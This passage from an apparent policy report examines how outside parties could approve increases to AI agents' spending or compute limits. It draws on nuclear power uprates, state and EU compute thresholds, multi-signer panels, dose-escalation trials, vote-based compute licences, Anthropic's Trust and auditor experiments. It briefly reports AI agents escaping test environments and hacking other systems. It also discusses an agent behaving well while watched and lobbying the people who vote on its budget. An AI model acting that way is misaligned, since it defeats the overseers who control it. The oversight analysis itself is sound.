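The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists all 172 power increases the agency has approved, which together added about as much generating capacity as eight new reactors. Refusals are harder to find. *Status Report on Power Uprates* (Borchardt, 2008) records one on 27 September 2007, when the NRC turned down an application from the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska because the agency had just suspended its approval of the type of flow meter the application relied on. The owner of the two Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland withdrew its application the same day for the same reason. The NRC approved increases for both reactors less than two years later.

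Other owners dropped planned increases for their own reasons. Duke Energy withdrew its application for Crystal River 3 in Florida in February 2013, when it decided to retire the reactor, whose containment structure had been damaged in 2009. *Status Report on Power Uprates* (Borchardt, 2013) reports that companies also cancelled at least ten planned increases for commercial reasons within about a year and a half.

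Nobody can work out a refusal rate from the NRC's lists, because they cover approved, pending and expected applications, and an owner that expects to be refused may never apply. A count of refusals would also understate the reviews' effect, because the NRC often withholds approval until the owner fixes something.

At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, for example, NRC staff doubted the owner's analysis of the steam dryer, which removes water from steam before it reaches the turbine. Faster steam can cause pressure waves that crack the dryer. The owner revised the analysis, put instruments on the dryer and compared the measurements with the predictions as the power rose. The review took seven months longer than its target. In 2012 the NRC suspended its review of three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina because the owner had not finished a safety system that the application assumed would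 be working.

NRC staff have a detailed standard for reviewing extended increases, which Morgan Stanley's staff lacked when they raised Rochdale's limit. NRC staff can also demand new analysis, and no customer needs an answer that day. This probably makes hasty approvals less likely, however many requests they refuse outright.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A reactor's power is much easier to measure than anything important about an agent. Plant operators calculate it mainly from the flow of feedwater, the water that turns into steam. To allow for error, NRC rules traditionally required owners to assume in certain accident analyses that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power. An owner that can prove its measurements are more accurate may ask for part of that margin back:

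possible increase = 2% − proven measurement error

An error of 0.5 percent therefore allows an increase of 1.5 percent. This is the basis of every measurement-based increase in the table.

Even so, the NRC (2007) reported that some plants had run up to a few percent above their licensed power since 2002, because their ultrasonic flow meters were less accurate than the makers claimed. One Westinghouse design caused this at six plants, according to the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*. The NRC concluded that the effect on safety was small because the accident analyses had spare margin.

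Regulators would have no such margin for an agent. Engineers can estimate how much hotter a reactor's fuel would get in a given accident. Regulators could measure the supplier's spending precisely, but no accepted calculation shows what would go wrong if a purchasing agent's monthly ceiling rose from $500,000 to $5 million. The supplier also wants a tenfold increase, while the largest increase the NRC has approved under this system is 20 percent.

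The timing also differs. Fidlow estimates that stretch and extended increases take five to seven years from the first plans to operation and cost more than $3,000 for each extra kilowatt. A 20-month review fits into a project like that, and the plant may then run for decades. But the supplier of an AI agent may well replace the agent's underlying model within 20 months.

There are also far more agents than reactors. The NRC approved about four increases a year over 44 years. A regulator that had to approve every increase in every agent's budget would be overwhelmed, so it would have to review only the largest deployers or the largest increases. The NRC's three tiers would be a sensible model.

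Reducing a limit can be quick even in the nuclear system. The NRC had approved an earlier increase for Fort Calhoun in January 2004, but the owner then learned that its new flow meter might be inaccurate. The owner asked on 7 May to return to the old limit, and the NRC agreed a week later.

### Staying just under the number

A developer can lawfully avoid a threshold by stopping training just short of it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the EU's threshold, although one trained with slightly more would probably be just as dangerous. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). California's definition doesn't allow this, but it counts later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training to just below it and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning.

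Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, can transfer abilities with much less computation. As first signed in December 2025, New York's law also applied to models whose developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The version that takes effect in January adopts California's threshold, which has no separate test for distillation.

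A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve, even if no one tries to avoid it. Suppose, hypothetically, that training became three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 FLOP with about 1.1 × 10^25, far below California's threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

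The revenue test leaves another gap. New York first defined a large developer partly by its computing costs, with a threshold of $100 million. The amended law uses revenue instead, so a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money but sells very little escapes the heavier duties. That seems a mistake to me, because computing costs are a better guide than sales to how powerful a developer's models are likely to be.

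### Calling it research

The EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

This exclusion became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

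The companies' argument is strongest for a model that has never been released. It is weaker for one already on sale, since the exclusion covers only what happens before release. A provider must also notify the AI Office once it learns that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends, so the Act applies to some unreleased models. The exclusion for testing also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that this phrase refers to planned trials of a product, whereas these agents were supposed to stay inside a laboratory system. I think the Commission has the better case where an agent reached outside systems, but the wording leaves room for a long dispute.

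A similar exemption for research would badly weaken a ceiling on agents' budgets. A frontier developer may run its most capable agents on thousands of chips for months, doing internal research, before it sells anything based on them. With the exemption, it could raise those agents' limits as often as it liked and ask permission only when it was ready to sell.

### Lobbying for a different law

Because a law binds every competitor, they all gain when the government loosens it. If 50 suppliers would each earn an extra $1 million from a higher ceiling, they could together spend almost $50 million on lobbying and still come out ahead. A single supplier would have little reason to pay for the whole campaign, but trade associations let suppliers share the expense, which lowers each company's cost of winning the government's consent.

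California kept the same figure of 10^26 from one AI bill to the next but lightened companies' duties. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to be able to shut down their models and later to undergo outside audits. Amendments proposed in the California Assembly would also have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The second, SB 53, passed a year later. According to a later analysis for the Assembly, before the bill passed, legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and reduced the duties of companies with revenue below $500 million.

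New York Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large under the act, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

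It is unclear how much of this was due to lobbying. New York's changes brought its law closer to California's, which makes compliance simpler for everyone, and lawmakers can have doubts about a bill without a company raising them. But a firm that can't cancel a law may still help rewrite it, and firms would have more reason to try if the law set a ceiling than they do when it requires them to publish reports.

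### When the government removes its own limit

The United States once had a federal threshold for reporting AI training. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and to report their safety test results and how they protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The commerce secretary could revise these figures. The order didn't require companies to get approval before training a model.

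President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. Companies didn't have to break or evade the rule to be free of it. Trump didn't need a vote in Congress to revoke the order because Congress had never passed it.

A statute is harder to remove, but it isn't permanent. Congress could pass a law overriding California's and New York's thresholds without either state's agreement. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state AI rules with a single federal law.

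Even a government that keeps its ceiling may start to want higher limits. In 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to help the nuclear industry get 5 more gigawatts from existing reactors by 2030, partly to meet growing demand for electricity. Power increases since 1977 had added about 8 gigawatts in total. A related order directed the NRC to shorten its reviews, and *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, describes meetings in December 2025 where companies and NRC staff discussed how to shorten them. Fidlow found no applications pending in February 2026 but expected several dozen by 2030. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks it may be the agency's most consequential in a generation.

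Reviews can be faster without being worse, since many past delays came from late or revised paperwork. But NRC staff now review power increases for a government that has set a target for extra power. A government hoping that AI agents will raise economic growth, or keep its companies ahead of foreign rivals, would put the same pressure on whoever approved the agents' limits.

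## The view that several independent parties should approve each increase

All the outside holders considered so far have some reason to agree to an increase. A card issuer earns a fee on what an agent spends, a model provider earns more when the agent computes more, and a government may want the economic growth. One way to avoid relying on any single holder is k-of-n approval, under which an increase takes effect only if at least k of n named parties sign it.

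For the clinics' supplier, the five signers might be the clinics' representative, an insurer, an accountant, an association of other local buyers and a former regulator. Three of them would have to sign to raise the spending ceiling.

### Counting the signatures

Suppose each signer wrongly agrees to a bad raise one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least three of them must then go wrong at once for the raise to pass. There are ten ways to pick three signers out of five, plus a small chance that four or all five go wrong:

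10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086

A bad raise therefore passes 0.86 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single approver. If each signer also wrongly withholds consent from a good raise one time in ten, the rule blocks a good raise 0.86 percent of the time too, because at least three signers must withhold consent to leave too few signatures.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Bad raise passes | Good raise blocked |
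|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a fourth signature stops another 81 of every 10,000 bad raises but blocks another 729 of every 10,000 good ones. If good and bad requests are equally common, the fourth signature is worth requiring only when a bad raise costs more than nine times as much as blocking a good one, and the fifth, which makes approval unanimous, only when it costs more than 729 times as much. The supplier's tenfold raise would cost everyone combined $3 million, so if blocking a good raise cost $1 million, three signatures would be the right number.

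More signers also make consent more expensive to buy, but the supplier has to pay only the three who ask for the least. If three signers would each sell a waiver for $100,000 and the other two would want $2 million, the supplier pays $300,000, well below the $1 million it gains from the raise.

### When the signers go wrong together

The low error rates depend on the signers making mistakes independently. If the same pressure influences all five signers in the same way, a bad increase passes 10 percent of the time under either a 3-of-5 or a 5-of-5 rule, the same as with one signer.

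Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that some pressure makes all five sign, and that they otherwise err independently, as before. A bad raise then passes about 2.8 percent of the time under a 3-of-5 rule and 2.0 percent under a 5-of-5 rule. Requiring all five to sign can't get the figure below 2 percent, and it still blocks about 40 percent of good raises.

The five signers in the supplier's case could easily come under the same pressure. All of them may be reading the same report, which the supplier wrote. If the agent has spent its budget by the 12th and clinics are short of syringes, the shortage pushes all five towards approval on the same afternoon. When Morgan Stanley twice increased Rochdale's limit, the supervisors who confirmed the increases had the same employer and the same lack of guidance as the colleagues who entered them.

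The choice of signers matters more than their number. An insurer and an association of other buyers would lose money in different ways if the agent went wrong, so they would be more useful together than two accountants. Each could get some evidence from a source other than the supplier, and they could vote before seeing one another's answers.

### Changing who signs

A panel may also be able to change its own membership. Petrie and Aarne note that an update to a chip's rules could alter the rules for accepting later updates, and the same applies to any panel. If three of the five signers can replace the other two, then once the supplier wins a 3-of-5 vote, its three supporters can appoint two more, and it will probably win every later vote.

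One remedy, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for chips, is to require different approvals for different kinds of change. Raising a spending ceiling might need three of the panel's five signatures, while changing the signers might need four signatures and three months' notice. Requiring all five would be too strict, because a signer could then veto its own removal, and the panel could not replace one that had gone out of business.

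The approval rule also needs to cover vacancies. If two signers resign and a raise still requires three signatures, the remaining three must all agree, so a bad raise passes 0.1 percent of the time and a good one fails 27 percent of the time. If a raise instead requires only a majority of the remaining signers, two signatures are enough and a bad raise passes 2.8 percent of the time. A fixed number is safer, and it gives the supplier a reason to get vacancies filled.

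### What a review has to settle in advance

Signers need evidence to judge a request. An escalation review is an outside examination that a deployer must pass before it raises a limit. For the clinics' supplier, it could work as follows.

1. The supplier states the ceiling it wants and why, and files the agent's orders, errors and complaints for the past six months. The payment firm sends its ledger directly to the reviewer, and the clinics report their own losses, so the supplier is not the only source.
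2. A reviewer named in the original contract, and preferably not paid by the supplier, examines the file and can demand more.
3. The reviewer reports to the signers, who must decide within 30 days of the supplier's request.
4. If too few of them answer, the old ceiling stays.
5. An approved increase lasts 90 days. To keep it, the supplier must file again with evidence from those 90 days. The increase also ends if the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model, because the record belongs to the old one.

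The fourth step greatly affects the panel's error rates. Suppose each signer fails to answer one time in five and, when they do answer, is wrong one time in ten. If silence counts as consent, each signer approves a bad raise 28 percent of the time, and the 3-of-5 panel does so 14 percent of the time. If silence counts as refusal, the panel approves only 0.45 percent of bad raises but blocks 14 percent of good ones. Refusal is the better default here because the supplier can apply again after an unanswered request, whereas the clinics may not be able to return stock bought under an unexamined increase.

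### Raising the dose in a drug trial

Doctors have long raised limits while still learning their effects. In the traditional design for early cancer drug trials, known as 3+3, they move up through a list of doses fixed before the trial begins.

1. Three patients receive the current dose, and doctors watch them for a set period, often three or four weeks.
2. If none of them has a serious side effect, of kinds that the plan defines in advance, the next group receives the next dose.
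3. If one of them does, three more patients receive the same dose. The dose rises only if none of these three has such a side effect.
4. If two or more patients at one dose are affected, the increases stop, and doctors usually settle on a lower dose.

If p is the chance that a dose seriously harms any one patient, then

chance of moving up = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

A dose passes if the first three patients are all unharmed, or if exactly one of them is harmed and the next three are all unharmed. A dose that harms one patient in ten passes 91 percent of the time, and one that harms half of all patients still passes 17 percent of the time.

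Reviewers would share this error too. Five reviewers who each applied the rule perfectly would approve the dangerous dose 17 percent of the time, however many signatures were required, because they would all be looking at the same few patients. The next step helps more than extra reviewers would. A higher dose should harm at least as many people, so the chance of passing both steps is at most about 3 percent.

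American rules for drug trials also let a company proceed without a reply from one party but not from another. A company planning to test a drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To exceed the highest dose in the plan, it must send the FDA an amendment but doesn't have to wait for a reply. It does have to wait for approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees the study. The clinics could likewise require their representative's signature and give the insurer, say, a right to object.

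Chandra and colleagues compare outside approval of an agent to the work of a clinical trial's data safety monitoring board, independent experts who watch the results and can recommend stopping. Such boards are more common in large, late trials. In small, early ones, the company's doctors and the researchers treating the patients often decide on each dose increase themselves, within a plan that outsiders have approved. A similar arrangement would suit agents. A panel could approve a schedule of increases and the evidence each one needs, then handle only the exceptions, but somebody other than the deployer should check that evidence.

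In one traditional schedule, the first increase doubles the dose, the next three add 67, 50 and 40 percent, and every later one adds 33 percent. The supplier's ceiling would rise from $500,000 a month to $1 million, then to about $1.7 million, $2.5 million, $3.5 million and $4.7 million. A sixth increase would reach the $5 million the supplier wanted, so at one increase a month, the tenfold raise would take half a year.

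The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug's side effects appear in patients whom doctors are already watching, but an agent may harm buyers whom nobody is monitoring. Some harms also appear only at scale. An agent with $1 million a month might never cause a glove shortage in a region, so its clean record would be weak evidence of what it would do with $5 million.

### Letting the people affected vote

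*Resourced Authority*, the August 2026 paper by Chandra and colleagues that proposed compute licences for named models, replaces the fixed panel with a larger vote. Each verified person has a supply of a special currency. Those who benefit from the agent contribute some of it to keep the agent running, and those it harms contribute to stop it. Chandra and colleagues score each side with a formula borrowed from quadratic funding, a method of paying for public projects:

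support = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)^2

In their example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The square root of 4 is 2, so the supporters' square roots add up to 10, and squaring that sum gives them a score of 100. The objector's square root is 6, which gives a score of 36. The objector loses by 64 points despite contributing more than all the supporters combined, 36 against 20. The formula multiplies a side's total contribution by its effective number of backers, which is five for the equal supporters and one for the objector.

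The agent receives computation only if it is certified as operating within safe bounds, the supporters' score reaches a minimum, and their lead over the objectors is large enough. The lead required to start the agent, called the start margin, is larger than the halt margin, which the lead must stay above for the agent to keep running. The table assumes a start margin of 50, a halt margin of 20 and an objector who contributes 36 every time.

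| Period | Supporters giving 4 each | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 − 36 = 64 | The agent starts |
| 2 | 4 | 64 − 36 = 28 | It keeps running |
| 3 | 3 | 36 − 36 = 0 | It stops |
| 4 | 4 | 64 − 36 = 28 | It stays off |

Two margins prevent the agent from switching on and off with every small change in opinion. Chandra and colleagues say the gap between them favours safety, because an agent needs a comfortable lead to start. But the gap also favours agents that are already running, as the second and fourth periods show.

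A bigger lead gives the agent more computation, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The result becomes a signed compute licence, which the chip checks by itself, so an increase doesn't need a separate vote. If a sixth supporter contributed 4 in the second period, the lead would grow from 64 to 108, and the agent's budget would rise automatically.

The formula also depends on knowing who is a real person. If the objector split the 36 among nine fake identities, each giving 4, the score would rise from 36 to 324. A supplier could invent supporters in the same way. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system verifies identities.

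### Who sets the terms of the vote

At the start of each period, the deployer commits to the start margin, the halt margin and the minimum score. A deployer that set all three close to zero could win with a few friendly votes. The commitment would bind the deployer only if someone else chose these figures, or at least had to approve any reduction in them.

The safety ceiling raises a similar problem. Chandra and colleagues put it outside the control of both the deployer and the voters and say it is certified through evaluations, but they do not say who certifies it. If the supplier's agent is already at its ceiling, the voters can only cut its budget, so whoever certifies a higher ceiling actually controls the limit. The paper is clearer about the key that signs the licences, which could belong to a group of stakeholders' representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent.

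Another figure converts the lead into computation. Chandra and colleagues also put this figure beyond the designer's control, but they suggest that the platform running the agent might provide it as a subsidy. A platform that could increase the subsidy could give the agent more computation for the same votes, up to the ceiling.

To persuade deployers to join, the proposal limits their liability. The deployer posts a bond, which it loses if an authorised run causes harm that an outside adjudicator confirms. The deployer owes nothing beyond the bond unless the agent exceeds its authorised terms, in which case the deployer's liability has no cap.

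This weakens one of the deployer's reasons to be careful. Suppose the supplier's expected harm of $5 million comes from a one-in-ten chance of causing $50 million in losses. The supplier would normally bear a fifth of those losses, or $10 million, for an average of $1 million. If a $2 million bond capped its losses, the average would fall to $200,000, and its gain from raising the limit would grow from $1 million to $1.8 million, leaving it more to spend on winning votes. The bond also goes only to people who contributed to stopping the agent, so a hospital that ran out of gloves but never took part in the vote would get nothing.

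Chandra and colleagues propose the system only for cases with an identifiable community, harm that people can reverse, outcomes that someone can check, and an agent that does more when it has more computing power. They rate an agent that manages a city's electricity grid as a strong fit, one that serves a member-owned business as a medium fit, and personal assistants, weapons and general chatbots as poor fits. The clinics' agent would be a doubtful case, because its orders do not grow with its computing power and the other buyers in the region are hard to identify. The system also excludes catastrophic harm, so it would not suit the frontier research projects for which chip-wide limits make the most sense.

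The hardest problem is that the agent can influence the people who vote on it. They judge it partly by its past behaviour, so it could perform well while they are watching, or argue its case to them. The clinics' purchasing agent talks to buyers and sellers all day and could mention every discount its budget had forced it to miss. Each voter it wins over matters under the formula, since a sixth supporter giving 4 adds 44 points, more than the lone objector's whole score. Chandra and colleagues would base compensation on confirmed outcomes instead of opinion and keep the agent's operation separate from its governance, but they say these measures do not solve the problem.

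### What Anthropic's Trust can refuse

AI companies already have some outside review, but it concerns their models more than any agent's budget. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to being an independent signer. In version 3.2 of its scaling policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust request an outside review of its Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also promised the Trust regular briefings, but none of these measures lets the Trust refuse anything.

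The order of events gives outside reviewers little power to delay a decision. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide what to develop or release, then share the report and their decision with the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but has not promised this.

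The reviewers have some independence. Neither they nor their organisations may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can criticise the company publicly as long as they keep its confidential information secret. But the July version lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers, provided that at least one of them reads each part, so a report with three reviewers could get only one opinion on each part.

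Anthropic must arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Trust requests one. Without a request, it must do so only for a heavily redacted report on a model that has crossed a particular threshold, roughly AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. The rule on redacted reports refers to models that have crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement triggers it. The Trust could remove the doubt by requesting a review.

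The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. Only then can the Trust block the decision. This 2-of-2 rule applies where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts such "veto points" among the commitments that matter most but observes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The board only has to consult the Trust first.

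The Trust could put pressure on the board by replacing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that it can elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats, but can't directly dismiss the chief executive. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a more limited power. The Trust elects three of seven directors alone, and the seventh, who could break a tie, can't be appointed or removed without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is to sit on that committee. Even with a sympathetic majority, the Trust would be slow to stop an increase because it would have to wait for the directors to act.

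Outside researchers can still uncover information that Anthropic would not otherwise publish. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR reached its conclusions with complete independence but acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made the work harder for others to check. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to continue at the same speed.

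### Illinois's auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require outside audits of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

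According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must also give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law and anything else the auditor reasonably needs.

The result is a report on how far the developer complied, with recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

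An auditor therefore cannot block an increase. A developer can raise an agent's limits in January without asking anyone, and the auditor may not arrive until December. Even then, the auditor checks only whether the company followed the law and its own published safety framework, not whether the increase was wise. If the framework sets no ceiling for the company's agents, the auditor cannot find that the company exceeded one. The audits would be more useful if the developer committed in its framework to getting outside consent before raising an agent's limits. The auditor could then check for the signatures, and the state could penalise a company that had not obtained them.

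Dario Amodei has proposed going further, with a law that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, as he says Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. Mathur reports that, under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test frontier models, and regulators could block their release, their training or their use inside the company if the risks were unacceptable. This power to refuse would extend to internal research, which a company can now expand on its own authority. No legislature has enacted the plan. Because it would apply to models, a regulator that had approved one would need a further power to limit how many agents the company could run on it, or how much each could spend.

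## Would an outside party refuse an increase?

A power to refuse increases is useful only if its holder sometimes uses it. Supporters of outside approval expect a party with no stake in an agent's work to turn down bad requests. Sceptics expect the deployer to pay that party, pressure it, or keep asking until consent becomes routine. Outside approval of agents' limits is new and has little track record, so the evidence comes from polluting factories, savers, lenders and the United States Congress.

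### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and how they were paid.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably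 reporting measurements they had never taken.

The study covered all 473 plants that had to file these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
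| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent without warning |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some plants in the existing system. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did.

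The reformed system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. A few plants in the existing system had extreme readings that inflate the estimate, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

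This pattern probably arose because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. For plants less than one and a half times over, it did so under 10 percent of the time.

Auditors in Gujarat had no power to refuse anything, so the experiment is more relevant to the reviewer who examines the supplier's file than to the signers who vote on its request.

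### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor and the chance of a surprise check at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the 80 percent fall.

The evidence on two parts of the package is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations after falling for a year. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but the bonus is the most likely explanation. Surprise checks also seem to have helped on their own. In the existing system, where nobody had warned auditors about checks, those whom the colleges had recently checked at one plant became more accurate at other plants in that system.

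The higher fee probably had little effect on its own. A firm working in both systems had the extra income whichever one it was working in, yet it reported differently in each. Without checks, an auditor could keep the extra money or give it back to the plant.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a reviewer who refuses an increase has a chance q of losing future fees worth R, and one who approves a bad increase has a chance b of being caught and paying a penalty L. The reviewer does better by refusing if

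b × L > q × R

Suppose the clinics' supplier hires the reviewer, who thinks refusing carries a 50% chance of losing $200,000 in future work. If checkers catch one bad approval in five, the penalty must exceed $500,000 to outweigh that risk, and a small firm may be unable to pay that much. If someone else assigns the reviewer, refusing costs no future work, so even a small penalty is enough. A bribe would add to what the reviewer loses by refusing, and the supplier could afford to offer up to $1 million. Random assignment also helps against bribery, because it gives the supplier less time to find out whom to approach and how much they would accept.

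The AI auditors that Illinois will require face the same temptation as auditors in Gujarat's existing system, because even an auditor on a fixed fee wants the developer to hire it again. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar problem with credit ratings. Researchers compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

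The reform looked affordable, costing about $1,300 per plant for benefits tentatively estimated at $7,300. But it ran for only two years, and the checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### A bank with no reason to open the lock

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a commitment device in which the bank holding the money gained little by releasing it early. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to design an account that locked each saver's money until a date or target amount the saver had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one. The bank allowed early withdrawals only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it required documents for each.

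Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28 percent) opened one. A year later, the people offered it, including the majority who had declined, had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. That difference was about 82 percent of their starting savings. The estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and it is not statistically distinguishable from the gain among people who only got a visit encouraging them to save.

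A second measure, less sensitive to a few big savers, gives a clearer result. People offered the account were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to raise their savings by more than 20%, and 6 points more likely than those who got only the visit. But half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit.

Six months in, no saver had used the exceptions. Within the year, 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 left the money where it was. The bank had no reason to want the deposits withdrawn, and a clerk could check a request against a hospital bill instead of judging how badly someone needed the money. But this was a weak test of whether the bank would refuse, since there is no sign that savers pressed it to let them out. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a saver with a target amount could have borrowed the shortfall for five minutes to release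 the balance, but they found no evidence that anyone did.

A later Philippine study, *When Commitment Fails*, suggests that savers who only partly understand their own lack of self-control adopt weak commitments and then break them. Those who understand it fully are more cautious about committing at all.

The savers' behaviour tells us little about companies, because a saver who keeps the promise gets the whole benefit, whereas the clinics' supplier gives up $1 million. The supplier can also hire lawyers, argue for an exception and offer the bank other business. The bank's position applies better to companies, because a holder with a short list of documented exceptions, and nothing to gain from granting others, has little to negotiate about.

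### The ceiling Congress keeps raising

Sceptics favour examples like the US debt ceiling, a legal limit on the federal government's total borrowing that the Treasury can exceed only if Congress passes a new law. Congress passed 63 laws adjusting or suspending the ceiling between 1978 and July 2025, about one every nine months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2025). Over that time the ceiling rose from $752 billion to $41.1 trillion, including $5 trillion that Congress added in July 2025. Congress has also suspended the ceiling eight times since 2013 instead of raising it, so no limit applied for a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026) counts more than 100 changes to the ceiling since the Second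 World War.

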